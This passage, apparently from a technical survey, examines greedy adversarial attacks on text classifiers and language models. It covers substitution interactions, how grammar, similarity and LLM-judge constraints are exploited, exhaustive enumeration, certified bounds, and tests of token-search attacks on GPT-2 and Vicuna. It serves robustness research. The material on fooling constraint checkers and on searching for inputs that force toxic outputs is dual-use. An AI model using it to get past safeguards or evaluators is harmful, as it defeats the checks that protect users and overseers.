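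Some scores exaggerate the problem. For targeted attacks, *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses a score that equals the probability of the target label until the attack succeeds, then jumps to 1. If the second substitution in the example took the log-odds just above 0, it would raise this score by about 0.88, although the probability would rise by only about 0.38.

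A linear classifier would therefore fail the test on nearly every text with two or more useful substitutions. The 299 failures show that the 63% theorem does not apply to these probability scores, but they are not evidence that words interact in a way that harms greedy search.

There is better evidence of interaction in an example that Liu and colleagues give from BERT, trained on IMDB reviews. The score is the probability of the label "negative", and the two substitutions put "cinema" and "get" into the text:

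| Substitutions | Probability | Natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00002432 | −10.624 |
| "get" | 0.00002724 | −10.511 |
| "cinema" | 0.00002664 | −10.533 |
| Both | 0.00003141 | −10.368 |

For probabilities this small, the logarithm is practically the same as the log-odds. On this scale, the gain from "get" is 0.113 on the original text and 0.165 after "cinema", so the violation is still present and the interaction is real. The joint gain in probability exceeds the sum of the two separate gains, and the curvature of the probability scale accounts for only about 15% of that excess.

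The interaction is modest, however. It accounts for 0.051 of the joint gain of 0.256, so the submodularity ratio for this pair is 0.80. The log-odds must rise by more than 10 before the label changes, so neither substitution brings the attack much closer to success.

Liu and colleagues also compared plain greedy search with a local search that can undo and swap its changes. In all six comparisons, greedy search's success rate was within three percentage points of the local search's. Any such interactions in those classifiers seldom caused greedy search to fail on a text where the local search succeeded.

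### How three words can defeat greedy search

Greedy search can still fail badly when a pair of substitutions is strong and its members are weak. Suppose the log-odds of the wrong label start at −2 and the limit is two changes. Three substitutions are available, at different positions:

| Substitutions | Gain in log-odds | Final log-odds | Probability of the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
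| a | +1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| b | +0.2 | −1.8 | 14% |
| c | +0.2 | −1.8 | 14% |
| a and b | +1.1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| a and c | +1.1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| b and c | +2.5 | +0.5 | 62% |

Greedy search tests a, b and c and keeps a. In the second round it tests a with b and a with c, and it ends at −0.9 with the label unchanged. It has then tested five of the six altered texts within the limit. The sixth, b with c, is the only one that changes the label.

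The gains are in log-odds and every score is exact, so neither the probability scale nor estimation error causes this failure. A search that first ranks the positions by the gains of their substitutes would also begin with a.

Without a, greedy search would succeed by taking b or c in the first round, since they tie, and the other in the second. Giving the attacker an extra option therefore makes the attack fail, which could never happen with exhaustive search. The limit of two changes also matters, because with a third the search would at least test all three substitutions together.

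The separate gains from b and c add up to 0.4, but together they gain 2.5, so the submodularity ratio is at most 0.16. For a ratio of 0.16, the general bound guarantees only 15% of the best gain. Greedy search gets 44% of that gain, but needs 80% to change the label. Searches that keep several texts in each round, or that can swap substitution a for another at the end, can find the successful pair.

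### Interactions in trained transformers

Researchers trying to explain language models' predictions have measured many interactions between words, usually by replacing some words with a mask token and recording how the output changes.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier labels it positive, and masking "never" makes the label negative. Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", and don't show that the effect comes from the combination. *Faith-Shap* (2022) reports a strong interaction of the same kind in BERT, between "Never" and "forgot" in a positive review.

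*Explaining Explanations* (2020) compares DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a convolutional network on short film reviews. DistilBERT picks up the positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which the convolutional network does not fully capture. DistilBERT is also more accurate, at 91% against 82%. So part of transformers' advantage seems to come from the interactions that the two theorems rule out.

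Not all of these examples make greedy attacks harder. A combination that supports the correct label is easy to break, because replacing either word may be enough. After replacing "never", the attacker gains little by also replacing "fails", so the pair gives diminishing returns. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) has a similar case in a positive review, where "couldn't" and "stop" have almost no importance to BERT separately but a strong effect together. This pair resembles b and c only for an attacker who starts without the two words and has to add both.

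Redundant words are the harder case. *Explaining Explanations* shows that when several negative adjectives describe the same noun, each one matters less to DistilBERT's prediction. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* finds the same kind of overlap in BERT between "stopped" and "mediocre" in a negative review. Because a second negative word adds little to the first, an attacker who wants a positive label achieves little by replacing only one of them. The gain comes with the second replacement, as with b and c. Greedy search is therefore most at risk on texts that make the same point several times, when the limit on changes is too low to replace every instance.

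Kang and colleagues compared how well additive explanations and explanations that include interactions predict a model's output when random words are masked. Including interactions made the predictions up to 20% more faithful, and most of the important interactions involved fewer than five inputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) finds that interactions among many words are close to zero on average in LLaMA-7B, an open language model. A few of these could still be strong, but the results suggest that pairs and small groups matter most.

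*ProxySPEX*, a follow-up by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), is more relevant to attacks because it measures DistilBERT's output before the softmax, which avoids the objection about probabilities. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, the accuracy of additive explanations levelled off as the number of queries grew, while explanations with interactions kept improving. The researchers also used each explanation to choose a fixed number of inputs to remove so as to change the output as much as possible, which is close to an attacker's problem. Across their datasets, the choices that accounted for interactions changed the output over 20% more than the additive ones. Exact greedy search would recover some of that difference because it retests after each change, whereas the additive method selects all its words from a single set of scores.

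Butler and colleagues also found that large interactions are usually hierarchical. They took the strongest interactions in each text, left out one word at a time, and checked whether the smaller group was also among the strongest. It was more than 80% of the time. This might seem to mean that pairs like b and c, which are weak separately but strong together, are rare.

That does not follow, because the measure averages each word's effect over texts in which the other words are randomly present or masked. Applied to b and c, with a left out, it gives each substitution a coefficient of size 0.625 and the pair one of 0.525. By this measure the pair is perfectly hierarchical, yet greedy search fails on it. Substitution b looks strong because half of the texts in the average already contain c, where b gains 2.3, but greedy search starts from the original text, where b gains only 0.2.

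The share of variance that an additive model explains has the same weakness. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) defines a measure of this kind for features inside a model, the fraction of the variation in behaviour that remains after fitting the best sum of individual effects. For b and c, with each present half the time, that fraction is 26%, so an additive model explains 74% of the variation even though greedy search fails completely.

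The masking experiments also differ from attacks in that they randomly hide about half of a text on average, while an attacker replaces a small share of the words with synonyms. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The experiments show that transformers have strong interactions, but not how often permitted synonyms interact strongly enough to mislead greedy search.

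Interactions between substitutions can be measured directly in short texts. With 20 words and eight substitutes for each, there are 160 single substitutions and 12,160 pairs, so about 12,300 queries would give every pairwise interaction on the log-odds scale. The same scores would show how often the best pair differs from the one greedy search chooses, and whether the difference changes the label.

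## What constraints and scores do to the search

An attack's constraints determine which texts are valid and affect which of those greedy search can reach. Greedy search usually discards any text that breaks a constraint, so it can reach a text only through a series of valid texts, each one substitution away from the last.

### Valid texts that greedy search cannot reach

Suppose an attacker wants to turn "The dialogue drags" into "The conversations drag". Changing the noun adds 0.9 to the log-odds of the wrong label and changing the verb adds 0.6, so together they raise the log-odds from −1 to +0.5 and flip the label. But changing only the noun gives "The conversations drags", and changing only the verb gives "The dialogue drag". A good grammar checker rejects both, so exact greedy search stops after one round without changing anything.

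A search that keeps several texts in each round also fails, as does one that can undo or swap single changes, because every route to the pair goes through an ungrammatical sentence. This can happen even if the two words don't interact inside the model. Here the pair is permitted but neither change is permitted alone, so the permitted sets of changes don't form a matroid, and greedy search is not optimal even though the score is additive.

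A search can find the pair if it tests changes at both positions together, as Lei and colleagues' joint search does. It can also subtract a penalty for each grammatical error instead of discarding the text. With a penalty of 1, neither change is worth making first, because changing the noun would lower the penalized score by 0.1 and changing the verb would lower it by 0.4. With a penalty of 0.5, changing the noun raises the score by 0.4, and changing the verb then removes the error. But a low penalty also means the search can finish with errors still in the text.

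An attack can also check only finished texts against the constraints, so that no one-word intermediate step has to be valid. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trains a model to write whole paraphrases and gives zero reward to any paraphrase that breaks a constraint.

Without a grammar check, greedy search can pass through ungrammatical texts, but it stops as soon as the label flips, even if the grammar is still wrong. TextFooler checks parts of speech but not agreement. In one example from Jin and colleagues, it changes "faces are" to "face are". It couldn't have corrected the verb, because it never changes certain common words, including "are".

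Grammatical errors are common in the output of published attacks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on 3,115 texts before and after attacks. The number of errors like "they does" rose from 7 to 78.

### When one change permits or forbids another

Some constraints depend on the surrounding words. A common one uses a language model to estimate how likely the text is, and forbids any substitution that lowers the log-likelihood by more than a set amount. Suppose the limit is 2. In "heavy rain", changing "heavy" to "torrential" might lower the log-likelihood by 1, and changing "rain" to "drizzle" might lower it by 1.5. Either change is allowed on its own, but "torrential drizzle" is so unusual that making one rules out the other.

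One change can also make another permissible. Suppose the original text is "The dialogue drags". "The conversations drags" lowers the log-likelihood by 1.8, "The dialogue drag" lowers it by 3, and "The conversations drag" lowers it by only 0.5. If the largest permitted drop is between 1.8 and 3, the attack can change the noun and then the verb, but it can't change the verb first. An importance-ranked search that reaches the verb first finds no permitted substitute, moves on and never returns to it.

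Jia and colleagues describe a problem with an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and alter a population of texts. The attack looks up similar words and computes language-model scores from the current altered text, so each change can allow or forbid later ones. This makes it hard to say which texts the attack is allowed to use, and a model's true robust accuracy is well defined only when that set of texts is specified.

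Jia and colleagues instead use the original text to fix the permitted substitutes for each word in advance. The attack may then combine these substitutes freely. This makes the search space easy to define and certified bounds easier to compute, and it avoids recomputing the language-model scores in every round.

However, fixed lists can't account for how the substitutes fit together. In the examples above, they would allow "torrential drizzle", because each word is acceptable on its own in the original phrase. They would exclude "The conversations drag", because "drag" is not acceptable after "dialogue".

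### Similarity to the original or to the previous step

Checks on meaning also need a text to compare against. TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference* describes two options, the original text or the text just before the latest change. If the search compares each text only with the previous one, many small changes can add up to a large one.

Meaning can drift even at a single position if the search may change the same word repeatedly. Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours. They found a chain from "good" to "bad" in which each word was supposedly similar to the next, and 19,122 words belonged to the same connected group. Forbidding repeated changes to a word prevents this, but the meaning of the sentence can still drift as the attack changes different words.

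Jin and colleagues define a valid text by its similarity to the original, but TextFooler's pseudocode and TextAttack's version both compare each candidate with the current altered text. TextAttack's version allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians between the embeddings of the two texts, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. If successive changes all turned the embedding in the same direction, the similarity to the original could fall to 0.54 after two changes and 0.07 after three. TextAttack's version also compares only a window of 15 words around each change, so a single check may not cover all the changes in a long text.

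Jin and colleagues' results don't show how much drift occurs. On SNLI, the altered sentences had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the originals, below the threshold of 0.5 that TextFooler used for each step. But these sentences average eight words, and TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the similarity check for texts shorter than the window. If the original code did the same, it never checked most of these sentences. That would explain why removing the check on SNLI lowered the average similarity only from 0.45 to 0.44 and accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 3.6%.

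Other attacks compare the altered text with the original. TextAttack's version of BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, does this after every change. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) describes a greedy attack on language models that, at regular checkpoints, compares the text altered so far with the same part of the original.

Comparing with the original limits the total drift but creates a different problem for greedy search, because each change uses up some of the similarity loss allowed for the whole text. Suppose the similarity must stay at or above 0.90 and the losses add up. Substitution A raises the score by 1.0 and lowers similarity by 0.08, while B and C each raise the score by 0.8 and lower similarity by 0.05. Greedy search takes A and can then add neither B nor C without going below 0.90, so it gains 1.0 when B and C together would have gained 1.6. Ranking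 substitutions by their gain per unit of similarity lost would find this pair, although that rule can fail in other cases.

### How the search exploits weak checks

Greedy search keeps the highest-scoring text that passes the checks, and a text may score highly because its meaning has changed. Suppose 50 substitutes for "love" in a positive review pass a similarity check, and 49 of them preserve the review's meaning, but the other is "hate". Only 2% of the permitted substitutes are invalid, but greedy search will probably choose that one because it changes a good sentiment classifier's output the most. The result then counts as a successful attack even though the classifier is right.

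The checks have many bad substitutes to catch. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in news texts. About 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "urge" can be a synonym of "recommend", but it doesn't fit in "I highly recommend it". These figures may overstate the problem, since Chiang and Lee identified the senses with an automatic tool that can make mistakes.

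They also looked at the word embeddings that TextFooler uses to find substitutes. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Most of the rest were unrelated words, though a thesaurus doesn't list every acceptable substitute.

The model that checks whether a change preserves meaning can itself be fooled. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from an attack on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is about two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model's prediction changes from entailment to contradiction. The new prediction is correct, but the sentence encoder that checks meaning gives the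 two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack would count the prediction as an error.

Morris measured how easy it is to fool the checkers by attacking them directly. The attack replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above a threshold. Ordinary attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as these antonym attacks. Morris infers from this that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. But the comparison doesn't show what share of the successful ordinary attacks were valid, and some short sentences may not have had three words with suitable antonyms.

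The experiment also compared two checkers, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore. BERTScore was better at separating synonym changes from antonym changes in a fixed set of altered sentences. When a search was selecting changes to get past the checkers, the Universal Sentence Encoder did better in all nine comparisons, although in one the difference was negligible. A checker's accuracy on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a constraint.

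Changing the search method doesn't remove the problem. The paraphrase attack that gives zero reward for invalid texts required similar meaning and acceptable grammar, but its developers still had to add more constraints by trial and error. One kept the paraphrase within 30 characters of the original's length, because otherwise the model could produce very short sentences.

### What happens when people set the thresholds

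Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate their agreement that an attack's changes preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset, and counted an attack as valid if its average rating was at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They also checked grammar with LanguageTool, which detected more errors in half of TextFooler's texts than in the originals.

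Jin and colleagues' own evaluation was much more favourable. Their judges rated TextFooler's film reviews at 0.91 on a scale where 1 means similar and 0 means dissimilar. Morris and colleagues' average for film reviews from the same dataset was 3.37, which converts to about 0.59 on that scale. The two studies attacked different classifiers and also asked their judges different questions. Jin and colleagues asked whether the texts were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts similar because they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

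Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words, and 0.98 between those of the original and altered passages. They also added LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. The search method stayed the same. They called the result TFAdjusted and tested it on BERT classifiers, then removed one constraint at a time. These are the attack success rates:

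| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word threshold | Without passage threshold | Without grammar check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

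The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on short film reviews, so Yelp just missed the standard. People also found the changes harder to spot. Their accuracy at telling real short film reviews from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (random guessing would give 50%).

The word threshold had the largest effect on all five datasets. On IMDB, removing it made the attack slightly more successful than the original TextFooler, even with the strict passage threshold and the grammar check in place. One substitution may barely change the embedding of a long passage, so a passage threshold can let through words that no reader would accept.

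Removing the grammar check added only 1.8 points at most, perhaps because the other two constraints already exclude most ungrammatical texts or because the checker misses many errors. Chiang and Lee found that the checker fails to detect most wrong verb forms. The re-evaluation reports no new grammatical errors for TFAdjusted, but that result was guaranteed because it used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors.

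Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to existing synonym attacks when the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. Their experiment clearly shows that most of TextFooler's success depended on loose constraints. It is weaker evidence that the models are robust, because strict thresholds also reject some good substitutes and can keep the search from reaching valid texts. A genetic search that needs much more computation did only slightly better under the same constraints on short film reviews, but it too had to go through valid intermediate texts.

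*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that a loose constraint lets through bad examples, that a strict one excludes good ones, and that the attack success rate alone doesn't reveal either problem. No threshold avoids both mistakes. The paper proposes a better sentence encoder as the constraint and uses human ratings to evaluate it.

### How often people still give the original label

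An altered review is a fair test of a sentiment classifier if its sentiment is the same, even if its exact meaning has changed. Liu and colleagues checked whether the sentiment stayed the same by having three volunteers label short reviews of films as positive or negative. The altered reviews came from attacks on BERT, with 100 from each of two search methods, particle swarm optimisation and local search. The volunteers' majority label matched the correct one for 87% of the original reviews, 79% of those altered by particle swarm and 78% of those altered by local search.

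People disagreed with the correct label for 21% or 22% of the attacked reviews, but also for 13% of the originals, so the attacks seem to account for 8 or 9 percentage points. If so, about nine in ten of the reviews that people could label correctly remained valid after the attacks. With samples this small, part of the difference could be chance.

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test and found that people gave the original and altered texts the same label in 92% of cases for short film reviews and 85% for SNLI. These results are compatible with the low ratings for meaning. Morris and colleagues print an attack that changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and many changes that damage a review's meaning this badly could still leave its overall sentiment clear.

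### Language models as judges

Newer studies use large language models to judge validity, which is much cheaper than asking people. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate the output of five attacks that have access only to the victim model's top label. On a measure intended to detect changes in meaning, where higher is better, the attacks scored 61% to 66% on film reviews and 73% to 87% on news. Their fluency scores were 28% to 38% on film reviews and 10% to 16% on news, so by this standard unnatural wording was a bigger problem than altered meaning.

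*perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text without changing its meaning, also uses a language model as the judge. It counts the edits between the original and reworded texts too, because a judge's approval of nearly identical texts is little evidence that larger changes preserve meaning. The rate at which the judge found the meaning unchanged had a correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity, the score that most attacks use. The two measures therefore agree only moderately, which leaves many cases where a search could exploit the difference.

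If an attack uses a language-model judge as a constraint in every round, greedy search will tend to find texts that the judge wrongly accepts, just as it does with sentence encoders. The attack would also need a judgement for every text it considers, and the usual query counts leave these judgements out. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate finished texts, which takes far fewer judgements and prevents the search from optimising against the judge.

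## How far greedy search falls short of the true worst case

To measure how much a search misses, researchers need to know what it could have found. For short texts, they can test every permitted version. For longer ones, they can compute a limit on what any search could achieve, or use a method that provably finds the smallest successful change. They can also build a search problem around a known solution.

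### Testing every permitted text

Huang and colleagues trained small text classifiers, each with a single convolutional layer of 100 filters. They attacked the classifiers with the gradient-guided method HotFlip, then ran the classifiers on every text in the search space.

The attacker could make up to three typos in each short film review from the SST dataset and up to two in each news story from AG News. Each typo replaced a character with one fixed neighbour on an American keyboard. In a separate test on the SST reviews, the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms from a paraphrase database.

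The film review with the largest search space for typos has 205 characters that can change. It has 205 versions with one typo, 20,910 with two and 1,414,910 with three, for a total of 1,436,026 texts including the original. Exact greedy search would test at most 205 + 204 + 203 = 612 of them. When the changes are synonyms instead of typos, no review has more than 5,136 versions. A news story can have 260,282 versions with up to two typos, and allowing a third would raise that to about 62 million, too many for Huang and colleagues to test.

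They trained the classifiers in four ways. Normal training uses only the original texts. Data augmentation adds versions with random typos or synonyms, and adversarial training adds the texts that HotFlip finds. Verifiable training minimises a mathematical bound on the worst case.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the original texts, under HotFlip and under enumeration. Accuracy under enumeration is the true robust accuracy. A text is vulnerable if the classifier labels it correctly but mislabels at least one permitted version. The last column is the share of vulnerable texts on which HotFlip succeeded, calculated from the other three columns.

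| Search space | Training | Original texts | HotFlip | Enumeration | Share HotFlip found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 3 typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 64% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 3 synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
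| | Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 92% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |
| | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 87% |
| News, 2 typos | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 66% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |
| | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 100% |

With typos in film reviews, the normally trained classifier kept 36.5% accuracy under HotFlip, but its true robust accuracy was 10.3%. So 72% of the reviews that survived the attack were vulnerable to typos HotFlip had missed. The adversarially trained classifier seemed far more robust, with 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, but its true robust accuracy, found by enumeration, was 25.8%.

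With synonyms, the gap was only about two percentage points. One likely reason is that the search space is much smaller. Another may be that synonyms tend to have similar embeddings, which makes the gradient estimate more accurate. The typo classifiers learned their character embeddings from scratch, and there is no particular reason for neighbouring keys to end up with similar embeddings.

### Single changes that HotFlip missed

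Huang and colleagues show four successful changes that enumeration found and HotFlip missed. Two use synonyms, replacing "provides" with "gives" in a positive review and "loudly" with "aloud" in "fails loudly". The other two introduce typos, changing "your" to "tour", and "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times ."

All four are single substitutions, so exact greedy search would have tested them in its first round. Since these classifiers have only two labels, it would have flipped the label in that round. The sentence with "sern" has 26 letters that can change, so its first round would have taken 26 queries. These misses are therefore due to estimation errors rather than interactions.

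The design of the film-review classifiers suggests that many of the other misses were estimation errors, though we can't tell how many from four selected examples. Each filter covers five neighbouring characters. The classifier averages each filter's output over the whole text and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Two typos at least five characters apart never fall within the same five-character window, so their combined effect on the log-odds is exactly the sum of their separate effects. In the review with 205 changeable characters, at most 4% of position pairs are close enough to interact.

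Exact greedy search should therefore come close to the true worst case on these classifiers, but Huang and colleagues did not run it. They also give few details of how they implemented HotFlip. For example, if their version checked the label only after making all three changes, it could have missed a typo that changed the label because a later typo changed it back.

Enumeration is possible for larger models too, if the search space is small. Liu and colleagues enumerated every permitted version of one film-review sentence for BERT. Their local search, which can undo and swap changes, came close to the best score. Using their theorem on local search, they calculated that its minimum score on this sentence was nearly 0.5, which is about where the label flips. But they needed the best possible score and the interactions across the whole search space to calculate this minimum, so the calculation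 can't replace enumeration.

### Bounding what any search could find

Interval bound propagation avoids checking every combination of substitutes by working with ranges of values. Suppose a classifier represents each word by one number. The first word's value, v₁, is 1.0, or 0.8 or 1.3 if a substitute replaces it. The second word's value, v₂, is −0.5, or −0.9 if its substitute replaces it. The classifier computes ReLU(2v₁ + v₂) and gives the correct label if the result is above 0.5.

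The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7, so all six texts get the correct label. In a deeper network, the method also computes the highest result, here 2 × 1.3 − 0.5 = 2.1, and passes both numbers to the next layer.

The ranges can become too wide because the method ignores that some values always change together. If two units both equal v₁, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.3, their difference is always 0, but the method subtracts the range from itself and gets −0.5 to 0.5. Such errors can grow from layer to layer.

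Separate ranges for each word allow every word to change at once, so Huang and colleagues use a smaller region for attacks with at most three substitutions. They multiply the effect of each single substitution on the embeddings by three, then include every weighted average of the resulting points and the original text. A text with three substitutions is the average of three of these points, so the region always contains it.

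Computing this bound takes about two runs of the network per text, however many changes the attacker may make. The bound was very loose for classifiers not trained for it. With word embeddings that place synonyms closer together, it could verify up to 33.2% more examples. Verifiable training, which makes the bound part of the training objective, worked much better. Its main disadvantage was that it lowered accuracy on the original texts, by 5.6 percentage points in the test with typos in film reviews.

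Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to IMDB reviews, which have far too many versions to enumerate. They also attacked each classifier with a genetic search. Together, the attacks and the certificates bracket true robust accuracy:

| Classifier | Training | Under attack (upper limit) | Certified (lower limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, IMDB | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
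| | Verifiable | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | Normal | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | Data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | Verifiable | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The limits for the verifiably trained IMDB classifier are 0.8 percentage points apart. Jia and colleagues tested it on 1,000 reviews, so even a perfect search could succeed on at most eight more of them than the genetic search did. The same maximum applies to greedy search, which they did not test. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the normally trained one.

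For the classifiers trained with data augmentation, the limits are too far apart to be useful. On SNLI, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 7.7% to 68.5%. The genetic search may have missed many successful changes, the bounds may be loose, or both. Many SNLI sentences are short enough to check every allowed change, which would narrow the range considerably.

Jia and colleagues also counted how many words the genetic attack changed when it succeeded. Against the verifiably trained classifier, it either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Errors that needed many changes had almost disappeared. Exact greedy search would probably find most of the remaining errors, since it tests every one-word change, keeps the best, and then tests every change to a second word.

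### Finding the smallest successful change

Another way to judge a search is to compare the number of changes it makes with the smallest number that would work. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, find this minimum with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. Each point is one version of the input, and each step is a permitted change with an assigned length.

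For every version of the text it has reached, A* adds the amount of change so far to a lower bound on the change still needed. It always continues from the version with the lowest total. When that version fools the classifier, no smaller change can, because every other route has a total at least as high.

For a linear classifier, the lower bound is easy to compute. If the log-odds of the wrong label are −3 and no single change adds more than 1.2, the attacker needs at least three more changes. The bound must never overestimate the number of changes still needed, or A* could delay exploring the shortest sequence and return a longer one.

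Kulynych and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that detects automated Twitter accounts. Its inputs were features such as the account's age and number of replies, rather than the text of tweets. It divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges. Each change either moved one numerical feature to the next range up or down, or added or removed one app from the list of apps the account used for posting.

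The experiment used 41 accounts that the model classified as automated. The minimum number of changes needed to flip the label averaged 2.2, and reaching 75% confidence in the wrong label took an average of 3.9. A search without the lower bound examined up to 32 times as many versions as A*.

They also ran a hill-climbing version of A* that keeps only the most promising version at each step, much as exact greedy search does. When the goal was just to flip the label, hill climbing found a solution with the fewest possible changes for every account. When the goal was 75% confidence, some of its solutions used more changes than necessary, by a factor of at most 1.2 (six changes instead of five, for example). A random search produced solutions with up to 11 times as many changes as necessary, so the task was not trivial.

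These results are about as favourable to greedy search as possible, because the effects of changing different features add up in a linear model. Steps can interact only within one feature, for instance when a range that lowers the score lies between the current range and one that would raise it a lot. Hill climbing may then make a different change, which might explain why a few of its solutions exceeded the minimum. The experiment does not show how greedy search would compare with the minimum on a transformer.

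Kulynych and colleagues also tried a nonlinear support vector machine, replacing the lower bound with a first-order estimate. A* still found the minimum cost every time, which they confirmed with the slower search. But this was not guaranteed, because the estimate can exceed the true remaining cost. For a neural text classifier, a valid bound would require a certificate such as an interval bound, which takes much more computation and may be too loose to help.

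Without a lower bound, one can still test all texts with one change, then all texts with two, and so on until the label flips. For a 200-word text with eight substitutes per word, the first two stages take about 1.3 million queries, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a small classifier. If none of these texts flips the label, any successful attack must change at least three words. This can be proved even when the full search space is far too large to enumerate.

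### Building problems with a known solution

Enumeration and certificates are hard to apply to language models because the attacker can often use any token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem in 2023, when two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, mostly failed to make the chat model Vicuna produce toxic text. Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were too weak. To find out which, they tested the attacks on problems known to have a solution, an idea they adapted from Zimmermann and colleagues (2022).

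Their problems were the GPT-2 test cases described earlier, built by placing token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages that nearly always lead to the same next token, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". The target was the rarest next token that any of these sequences produced, and a search passed if it found any sequence that produced it.

The targets had a frequency of about one in a million sequences. Carlini and colleagues made eight sets of problems, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They then repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed. These are the average success rates:

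| Tokens available to the search | ARCA | GBDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better method failed on more than two-thirds of the problems, so its failures on Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because building the problems takes so many queries, but they expected the searches to do no better on models that are harder to attack.

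If one sequence in a million produces the target, a million random sequences would include a solution about 63% of the time. So random search would beat both methods with enough queries. A method that uses far fewer queries could fail most of these tests and still be efficient. The tests measure how much a search misses, which is what matters when someone uses a failed search as evidence of robustness.

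The problems were also harder than those the methods were designed for, because the attacker's tokens came before a fixed passage and had to influence the output from a distance. Carlini and colleagues point out that both methods largely succeed at their original tasks.

Later work on *inversion*, recovering a model's input from its output, provides similar problems on a larger scale. *Was it Slander?* (2024) distinguishes exact inversion, where the search must recover the original input, from weak inversion, where it may return any input that makes the output at least as probable as the original did. The original input solves both, so a solution always exists.

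*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces SODA, a search method that recovers a model's input from its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. SODA recovered natural sequences of up to 17 tokens without any false positives, and found the exact input four times as often as the strongest earlier method. The models had between 33 million and 3 billion parameters, and input length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than model size did.

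Search methods have therefore improved at finding solutions that are known to exist. But these results are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 tests, because a full set of logits gives the search much more information than a single target token, and SODA is based on the continuous optimiser Adam rather than on greedy substitution.

*TROPT* (2026) describes a framework for running many token-search methods on the same tasks and comparing them. This can show which method is strongest. Adding problems with known solutions would also show how much that method still misses.

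### When a model learns to resist the search

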